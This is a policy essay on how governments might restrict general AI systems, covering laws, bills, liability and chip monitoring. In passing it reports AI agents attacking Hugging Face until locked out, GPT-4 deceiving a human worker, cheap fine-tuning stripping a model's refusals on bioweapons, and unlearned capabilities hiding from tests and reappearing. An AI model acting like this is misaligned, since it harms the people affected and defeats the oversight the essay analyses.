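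Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Common Dreams reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the essay, and that OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too.

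The evaluators would help with the problem of confidence, but so far the companies have not given them the full access they promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide, which makes real access expensive and annoying.

American antitrust law makes it harder for AI companies to agree among themselves to slow development. It restricts deals between competitors to limit output, and Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a slowdown agreement as one. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, and lawyers were still publishing advice on the problem in November (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*). Congress could pass an exemption to allow such an agreement, but that wouldn't make companies join it or keep to it.

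On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An auditor might raise the chance of detecting a breach, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it. In the game, F is therefore zero, and so is p × F, however good the auditor is. The accord could still help companies that mainly need to know what their rivals are doing, if the auditors' findings reach those rivals.

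### Six weeks' delay

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic says it will extend the delay, which is at least six weeks, if the improvements aren't good enough by January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account, reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

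Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Not all of his rivals slowed down with him. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic had released two new models earlier in November.

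Anthropic is also testing a rule against using a new leading model to improve the next generation for 14 days after the model's training ends. Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. So the company thinks a wait four to six times as long would be right if its rivals had to wait too. Some of the gap may be caution about an untried rule, but it is roughly what one would expect if competition limits restraint without eliminating it.

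Amodei similarly writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But the rules he wants would require testing of general systems and slow their development. He considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. None of these companies has offered to build only narrow models.

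The two-company game may therefore be wrong to assume that both developers would be happiest if both stayed narrow. If Amodei would rather see several companies build general systems carefully, a law that kept them all narrow would overrule them instead of helping them reach an outcome they already prefer. Given the record of 2026, developers are very unlikely to stay narrow voluntarily, but their calls for regulation are not support for the regulation that advocates of narrow AI want.

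### The case for rules on models

Advocates of model-level rules argue that regulating only particular uses of AI puts the duty on the wrong company. Under that approach, a government could bind developers without regulating models, by setting rules for AI in medicine, hiring or banking and punishing anyone who broke them.

Suppose 3,000 companies build products on one general-purpose model, and the model has a hidden flaw. If each company has to test for it, they will do the same work 3,000 times. They can prompt the model, but they usually can't examine its training data or retrain it from scratch, so they can't properly fix what they find. The developer can test once and correct the flaw for everyone.

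The AI Now Institute used this argument in 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The first draft sorted AI systems mainly by use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In a policy brief signed by dozens of researchers and organisations, the institute argued that general-purpose models carry risks of their own, which spread to the products built on them. Despite its scorn for talk of AGI, it wanted regulators to cover the development of these models as well as their use, and to stop developers from escaping responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The final Act places some duties on developers of general-purpose models.

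Three American law professors, Arbel, Tokson and Lin, make the fullest legal case in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They want regulators to approve new AI systems before release and to examine how developers design, train and test them. They argue that some risks exist wherever a system operates. For example, a system that can infer personal details from phone-use records threatens privacy whatever its maker intended. They also argue that customers will use general systems in ways the developer didn't plan. Writing a separate law for each danger, they say, would be slow and leave gaps, and lawmakers can't write one for a danger nobody has foreseen.

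Arbel and colleagues do not think a large AI catastrophe is likely, but they rely on maximin, a rule that says to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule is hard to apply because people can imagine terrible outcomes with or without strict regulation. Someone might argue, for example, that the worst result of strict regulation is a pandemic that a better model would have stopped. A government using maximin first has to judge which disasters are plausible enough to count, and much of the argument depends on that judgement.

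The professors also describe an experiment that complicates the claim that only a developer can change its model. Researchers at MIT did about $200 worth of fine-tuning on an open-weight model that had cost Meta an estimated $5 million to train. The original refused to help with acquiring the 1918 influenza virus, but the fine-tuned version gave step-by-step advice. A developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so a rule that applied only after release would come too late. The case for checking models before release is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for those that stay on the developer's own computers.

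The Hugging Face attack is the best example for advocates of model-level rules. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, which was not part of any product, so a law on how particular industries use AI would not have covered it. Amodei now wants developers to assess risks when they start training a leading model and when they start using it internally, and wants authorities to be able to stop either. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the sponsors of three state AI laws, also called the summer's incidents a warning shot.

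Rules on use are still necessary. A developer can't know that one hospital's records contain an abbreviation that the model misreads, and a medical regulator is better placed than an AI regulator to decide how accurate a diagnosis must be. In *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, Rao (2026) reports that in October one of the field's pioneers compared AI to medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Aviation authorities both certify the design of an aircraft and license the pilots and airlines that fly it.

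### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic limits on models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products as separate stages. Each takes time, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades. If they are right, governments can respond as problems appear. They advise governments to reduce uncertainty about AI's effects and build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

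Slow adoption is no protection against criminals, who don't have to wait for a company to reorganise itself. The pair accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, written in May 2026, and give a separate argument about misuse. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it

- restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen
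- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm
- bypasses the normal democratic process, for example through an emergency order.

They don't rule out such measures, but they want a stronger justification for a measure that meets more of these conditions.

Their main objection to restricting models is that it relies on a single barrier. Nuclear arms treaties are somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They think AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are public and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier would fail and society would have no other defenses prepared.

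They cite encryption as a historical warning. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Resilience would mean putting defences in many places. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that find software flaws by feeding in huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been far better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders learned to run them on their own software first. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar AI-assisted testing for hospitals, schools and power grids. They also want better screening of DNA orders, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI. They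 admit that earlier changes were painful, with teenagers briefly able to bring down major websites, and that AI could again favour attackers for a time.

This is a strong argument about misuse, including misuse of the narrow biological models that a limit on general systems would not cover. It is weaker when applied to loss of control. Kapoor and Narayanan object to burdening toolmakers for other people's crimes, but at Hugging Face the toolmaker's own agents carried out the attack. The bans that campaigners want would also be less extraordinary than an emergency order, because Congress or Parliament would pass them through the normal democratic process. They would still restrict companies before the worst harm had occurred.

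Resilience did help at Hugging Face, whose staff locked the agents out. It can also be combined with rules on models. In June Anthropic proposed both duties for leading developers and spending on defences against biological and cyber attacks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves support transparency rules and outside audits. They disagree with the campaigners about whether a government should stop a company from building or releasing a model.

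### Existing law and liability

Other critics think governments already have most of the laws they need. Sam Raus, writing in Townhall, argues that if an AI system commits fraud, hacks a network or steals intellectual property, the authorities should enforce existing laws, and that lawmakers could fill any gaps with narrow rules. He wants policy to deal with what AI does, however intelligent it becomes, and he notes that superintelligence has no agreed definition.

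This approach doesn't require anyone to say which models are too general. But laws against hacking generally require that a person meant to break in, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. Punishment also comes after the harm. Society can tolerate that for most crimes, because the harm is limited and the threat of punishment deters others. It is harder to accept if the harm might be too large to repair.

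Liability, whether ordinary or strict, is a middle course. A company can build what it likes but has to pay for what goes wrong, even if nobody intended the harm. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a 2025 proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball, relies on liability. He argues that American courts can already hold AI companies liable under ordinary common law. He would add a duty to publish safety plans but leave development unregulated. He would also bar states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years, to give everyone time to learn more.

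Expected damages work like the penalty in the game, with p as the chance that a court will make the company pay and F as the amount. The company decides which precautions are worthwhile, and it usually knows more about its system than a regulator does. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss is at most $20 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If claimants would win only half the time, the figure falls to $10 billion.

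Compulsory insurance could raise the amount available, but probably not to trillions of dollars. This helps explain why some advocates want personal penalties. The bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would allow prison sentences of 20 years. Liability works well for moderate harms that a court can trace to a company, but poorly for the catastrophes that campaigners fear most. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and would let courts hold a company responsible even if it had followed the regulations. A bipartisan Senate proposal combines the two by giving developers a legal duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models.

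### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

When Amodei called for regulation, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. In response, The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued about 50 years ago that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors, and a rule that costs every company the same amount hurts small ones most.

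The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applies this to Anthropic. It says that heavy regulation would strangle new companies and that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's business. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine notes that some of METR's funding comes from a charity whose co-founder, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. Anthropic has also agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An inspector paid by the company it inspects has a reason to be lenient. A public agency would avoid that problem but would still be open to lobbying. The technology founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker, complains that Amodei says nothing about how to keep the officials honest.

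Lawmakers can exempt small companies. Anthropic's June proposal would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A new company could grow a long way before it had to comply, which answers the complaint about start-ups fairly well. The exemption doesn't help a mid-sized company about to reach those thresholds, or users of open-weight models if the largest developers stop publishing them.

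The risk of entrenchment also depends on the kind of rule. Licences and audits add costs that leading companies can bear more easily than their challengers. A fixed limit on how powerful a general model may be would instead hold the leaders at that limit while everyone else caught up. Customers could then choose between many similar general models, and companies would have to compete on price or specialised products. If Anthropic or OpenAI wanted only to protect its position, it would do better to ask for audits than for the limit that advocates of narrow AI propose.

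## How do laws and bills separate general from narrow systems?

A law that limited general systems and left narrow ones alone would need a test to tell them apart. The European Union has such a test and uses it to decide which developers must document and assess their models, but doesn't stop anyone from building a general one. The American and British bills would stop some developers, but rely mostly on other tests, such as how much computation went into a model or whether it could defeat the armed forces. None of these laws or bills requires developers to build only narrow models.

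### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition applies regardless of how the developer sells the model.

The Act doesn't say how many tasks a model must be able to do to count as general-purpose. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a more practical test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make pictures or video from written instructions. This is only an indication, and the guidelines give examples of large models that don't count, such as those trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, play chess or simulate the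 weather. The transcription model produces text, but the Commission would still treat it as narrow because it can do little else.

The makers of GraphCast and AlphaFold should find this reassuring. The Act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. But the indication depends on what a model produces, which is a poor guide to danger. The largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per letter, its training took

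6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is more than 20 times the Commission's figure, but Evo 2 generates DNA, so it falls outside the indication. The language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without material on biological weapons took only about 2 × 10^22 FLOP each, so they fall outside it too, although they can answer questions on many subjects.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk". A model is in that category if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission within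 two weeks, although it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by simulating attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order developers to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

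It is less clear whether the Act covers a powerful model that a company never releases. The definition excludes models that developers use for research before putting them on the market. But one of the recitals that guide the Act's interpretation indicates that models with systemic risk should always be covered. This uncertainty affects research models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

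California and New York have written similar tests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained on broad data, designed to produce general output and adaptable to many tasks. Their training must also have used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Developers must publish information about these models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same 10^26 figure. Neither state requires developers to get approval before building a general model.

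### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar had not released the full text of their bill when they announced it on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A text now exists, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493 and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

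The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, and each has its own test. The pause applies to "advanced" systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. Until the department had its staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

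This test measures only computation. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs. Most specialised medical and scientific models are well below the threshold. Evo 2 used about a fifth of the computation needed to reach it. But a successor that used five times as much would be subject to the pause, even if it still handled only DNA, unless the bill makes an exception for narrow models.

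The permanent ban does define superintelligence partly by breadth, but its sponsors changed the wording between the announcement and the introduction. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as a system with abilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred to an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains" and didn't mention modifiable systems.

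The new wording is much narrower. Suppose a regulator divides intellectual work into 20 domains, and a system equals humans in eight and exceeds them in another two. Ten domains could reasonably be called a broad range, so the first definition would probably cover the system. The second would not, because the system exceeds humans in only two domains.

Either version would also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its breadth, so in principle a narrow model could meet this part of the definition if its one skill were dangerous enough.

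Roll Call also reports that the bill would ban systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Casar said the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

### The UK's test of power

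ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the group drafted in May with help from a parliamentary lawyer, defines superintelligence without mentioning breadth. The term covers any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can defeat, bypass or displace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons quote a nearly identical definition from the version introduced in September, which also keeps the draft's controls on precursors, new criminal offences and duty to seek an international agreement.

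This definition doesn't cover ordinary medical and scientific tools, and it won't become outdated as computing gets cheaper. But it doesn't require a system to be broadly intelligent or to act without human direction. A program that had learned only to jam military radar might meet the definition if an enemy could use it to disable British air defences. ControlAI's proposed wording for a different bill, in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, would exclude the radar program, because under that wording a superintelligence must be able to compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

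No one could safely test whether a system can defeat an army, so the draft also restricts skills that would suggest a system was getting close. Ministers would have to list four of these "precursor skills":

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful actions
- acquiring money or other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons.

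Under the draft, a system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", meaning without meaningful human direction of the important steps. A protein model is not acting independently if a biologist chooses the target, asks the model for designs and decides which to test, but a planner that made those decisions itself would be. The draft is therefore closer to Bengio's view that agency is the main danger than to the case for narrow AI.

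The draft would still restrict general models heavily. Developers would have to take precautions against any material improvement in the four skills, including filtering their training data and not rewarding the relevant behaviour. They would also have to identify and manage other abilities likely to transfer to those skills. For example, learning to program helps a model break into computers, and learning how people think helps it manipulate them. Long-term planning could help with all four. A weather model has few such abilities, while a better general model is likely to have many. The precautions must be proportionate to the risk, but it is hard to see how a developer could keep improving a general assistant without improving some of these skills.

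Some narrow systems would face restrictions too. A security company might train an agent to break into its clients' networks to find weaknesses they can fix. Under the draft, work designed to make a precursor skill materially better counts as facilitating superintelligence, and intending to produce benefits is no defence. A trading program that learned to make large profits on its own might also count as improving at acquiring money. For facilitating superintelligence, an individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

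Developers could commit an offence without intending to. If their work materially improved one of the four skills, a court would presume it carried a substantial risk of facilitating superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developers had failed to consider the risk properly or had gone ahead when a reasonable person would not have.

Automated AI research would be a separate offence, also punishable by life imprisonment. The offence covers systems that do a substantial part of the research and choose or influence its goals, designs or methods without a person approving each important stage beforehand. The draft counts designing specialised AI chips as AI research. The ban could therefore cover Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, a narrow model that arranges the components of a chip, if engineers let it decide the layout without approving each important stage.

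Parts of the May draft also need tidying. For example, the clause that sets the penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9).

### Aguirre's caps and tiers

Aguirre proposes several tests that would apply together. He suggests that governments cap the computation used to train any AI system at 10^27 FLOP, to limit how powerful it can become, and the rate of computation used to run it at 10^20 FLOP per second, to limit how fast it can operate. A computer working at the running cap would take about 116 days to do as much computation as the training cap allows.

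The running cap is higher than it might look. Suppose a model uses a trillion parameters to produce each token, at about two operations per parameter. An agent that produced 100 tokens a second would then need

2 × 10^12 × 100 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second

The cap would allow 500,000 of these agents to run at once, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which involved far fewer agents, unless the attacking agents each used vastly more computation than these. The cap is better suited to preventing a superintelligence that runs on enormous amounts of hardware.

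Below the caps, Aguirre would regulate systems according to how many of his three properties they are strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in only one would face rules suited to its use. One strong in two would need registration, independent audits and a "safety case", a documented argument that the risk of major harm is acceptably low. A system strong in all three would need approval before training and much stronger evidence that people could control it. Its developer would also face strict liability. Developers could avoid this by keeping their systems more limited, under exemptions Aguirre calls safe harbours.

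This design gives companies a reason to make a system narrower or less autonomous, which a compute threshold alone does not. However, a company can record how much computation it uses, while Aguirre's properties have no agreed scale. A regulator would have to decide how much generality counts as "strong", and for a company near the boundary, a lot of money would depend on that decision.

### Five systems compared

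To compare the tests, suppose a leading general model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is within Aguirre's range for early 2025. The five systems are:

- a protein model trained on proteins alone with 10^24 FLOP
- a coding agent that a small company made by fine-tuning the leading model with a further 10^24 FLOP
- a chatbot trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP after its developer had filtered biology out of the data
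- a bank's chatbot, which is the leading model with instructions to discuss only banking
- a laboratory system in which a language model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP plans the work and directs several small narrow models.

The table shows how each text would probably treat them. For Aguirre's proposal, it gives the liability that their developers would face.

| System | EU AI Act | US bill | UK draft | Aguirre |
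|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | Not general-purpose | Too small for the pause, but banned if it helps design weapons | Mostly unaffected while people direct it | No special liability |
| Coding agent | Built on a model with presumed systemic risk | Paused | Restricted, because programming helps with hacking | Strict liability |
| Chatbot without biology | Presumed systemic risk | Paused | One precaution taken, other skills still restricted | Ordinary liability if it only answers questions |
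| Bank's chatbot | Built on a model with presumed systemic risk | Underlying model paused | Underlying model restricted | Ordinary liability if it only answers questions |
| Planner with narrow models | Planner is general-purpose, without presumed systemic risk | Too small for the pause, but the ban could apply | Restricted as a single system if it has a precursor skill | Strict liability if the whole is highly capable |

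None of these systems would reach the 10^26 operations in the California and New York laws.

The EU and American compute tests treat the bank's chatbot the same as the model underneath it, which is sensible because instructions don't remove any of the model's abilities. The pause also makes no exception for the filtered chatbot, although filtering is a much stronger safeguard than instructions. A developer who spent money on filtering would get nothing in return until the department wrote its rules. In Europe, the developer could at least argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, but removing the model's knowledge of biology wouldn't reduce the risks of hacking or loss of control.

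The laboratory system is a harder case for compute thresholds. The planner used half the computation that would trigger the American pause, and the narrow models add little. If a regulator applied the threshold to each model separately, a company could build a broad system from parts that each fall below it. If lawmakers instead added up the computation of all the parts, a harmless collection of unrelated programs might exceed the threshold.

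The UK draft deals with this better because it applies to AI systems, which it defines broadly enough to include several models working together. Ministers would also have to report each year on whether abilities were combining to bring a precursor skill close to a dangerous level. Under Aguirre's proposal, a court could also judge the planner and its tools as a whole, but it would have to decide whether to hold the laboratory or the makers of the parts responsible.

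The coding agent is a large model changed by a small company, so the rules must settle who has to comply. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small company usually takes on a model developer's duties only if its changes used more than a third of the original training computation. For the coding agent, a third is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 17 times what the company used, so the duties stay with the original developer. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but a small amount of training can drastically change a model's behaviour, as it did when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code. Someone who trained an open-weight version of the filtered chatbot on the missing biology would probably also use far less than a third of the original computation.

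The American pause has the opposite problem, because it would forbid any fine-tuning of a system above the threshold, however small the change. If the bill has no exception for repairs, a developer couldn't retrain a model already on sale to fix a dangerous flaw, and a hospital couldn't adapt one to its own records.

### Do the bans cover products already on sale?

The first American definition probably covered chatbots that already existed. Aguirre wrote in March 2025, 18 months before the bill, that general-purpose systems were as good as typical humans at a wide variety of tasks. A prosecutor could have argued that those chatbots "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The revised definition is less likely to cover them, because it requires a system to exceed humans in most domains.

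It still leaves open which humans the system must exceed. A chatbot might know more law than most adults but less than a good lawyer. Aguirre raises the same difficulty about the phrase "human-level AI". A regulator could also change the result by dividing the domains differently. If mathematics, physics and chemistry counted as separate domains while all physical and social skills together counted as one, current models would look much closer to the threshold.

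Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That seems right under the bill's definition of superintelligence, but its list of precursor characteristics could cover many more systems. GPT-4 showed a capacity to deceive people when it misled a human worker in a 2023 test. Drug-discovery software proposed nerve agents in 2022, which arguably shows a capacity to help design chemical weapons. Many coding agents can edit the software that runs them. Unless the bill or the new department sets a minimum level for each characteristic, the ban would cover much of what companies already sell, including some narrow models.

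The UK draft largely avoids this problem because a developer can keep a model that already has a precursor skill. The offence is to improve the skill deliberately or recklessly, or to ignore the required precautions. Ministers could still order a company to restrict an existing system if one of its skills threatened national security. Each order would last up to six months, and ministers could renew it.

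The American bill would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which could keep products on the market that the precursor ban would otherwise prohibit. But unlearning often only hides a capability, so a model could pass the department's tests and recover the capability later. The UK draft requires filtering, which is more reliable but has to take place before or during training, so it can't fix a model already on sale.

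Uncertainty about what a law covers matters more when people can go to prison for breaking it. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and the bill allows sentences of up to 20 years for some reckless violations. The department could reduce the uncertainty by publishing tests and pass marks before anyone faced prosecution. The bill's term for the systems it would ban has also become less clear. Common Dreams reports that President Trump has directed his administration to write "super intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence". That wouldn't change the bill's definition, but a government document could now use almost the same term for a weather model.

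## Could a limit on general systems be enforced?

A government that has clearly defined the systems it wants to forbid, and is willing to enforce the ban, still has to find out who is building one and stop them in time. A model is only a file, and research ideas spread through papers and conversation, so most proposals would have governments monitor the computers used for training.

### Why chips are the usual target

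Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for regulating compute. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a lot of power. Governments can deny people access to advanced chips by controlling sales. And computation can be measured, so a law can set a numerical threshold.

Researchers often measure computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a chip that can do about 10^15 operations a second. Suppose it sustains 40% of that during training. To reach Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds), a developer would need

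10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 320,000 chips

At about a kilowatt each, they would draw 320 megawatts, roughly a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Very few companies can make such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors lost track of new chips, governments could halt production at a handful of sites.

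### From the factory to the data centre

Governments could apply controls at several points between the chip factory and the finished model. Some of these controls already exist, but mostly to keep advanced chips away from China.

| Control | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Restrict who can buy advanced chips | In force in the US |
| Customer checks | Identify who rents large amounts of computation | In force in the US, aimed at companies from restricted countries |
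| Reports from cloud providers | Tell the government who uses how much | Proposed in the UK |
| Chip register | Records the owner of each chip | Proposed, and feasible soon |
| Location checks | Show roughly where a chip is | Demonstrated, and close to becoming US law |
| Inspections | Confirm which chips are in a building | Feasible now, if inspectors get access |
| Meters in chips | Count the operations a chip performs | Still in research |
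| Operating licences in chips | Stop an unlicensed chip from working | Still in research |

The newest control is a November 2026 American rule on renting chips remotely. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a company from China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

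This shows that a government can demand records about quite small amounts of computation. But the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so an American company can train as large a model as it likes.

A limit on general models would require similar records for every large customer. Under ControlAI's draft bill, ministers would designate the main suppliers of computation, which would have to record who their customers were, how much computation each customer used and, where known, what for. Suppliers would also have to report their capacity regularly and report any suspected offence. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required some reports of this kind, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

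Cloud companies already keep much of this information for billing. Ansari reports that software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, in tests where customers had no reason to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who deliberately disguise their training. An inspector who knows that a customer is training a model also can't tell from that alone whether it is a protein model or a chatbot. The EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers to report their own training totals, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

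### Locating a chip and switching it off

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found it more cost-effective than physical inspections but recommended a small number of inspections as well.

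The chip industry's trade association called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026), though Nvidia has not confirmed this. But Nvidia will now require some cloud companies outside the US to use its location-tracking software, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. She also reports that congressional leaders have agreed to put the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking for exported chips, into the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed the bill when she wrote.

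The Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* notes that the Act's text cannot be read to require a kill switch. Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

Aguirre wants chips to help enforce his caps. The H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari warns that the counters offer little protection against tampering because designers built them to help engineers find faults. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Even if chip companies started today, the meters would not be common until the early or mid 2030s.

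For now, a cap would depend on records and inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if data centres let them in. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technology, though verifying some would require major investment.

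### Could anyone hide a large project?

Advocates of a limit answer doubts about enforcement by arguing that the largest projects are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten tested this against public data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million. If those were as fast as H100s and all in one place, they could reach 10^27 FLOP in about a month, but they would draw about a gigawatt of power.

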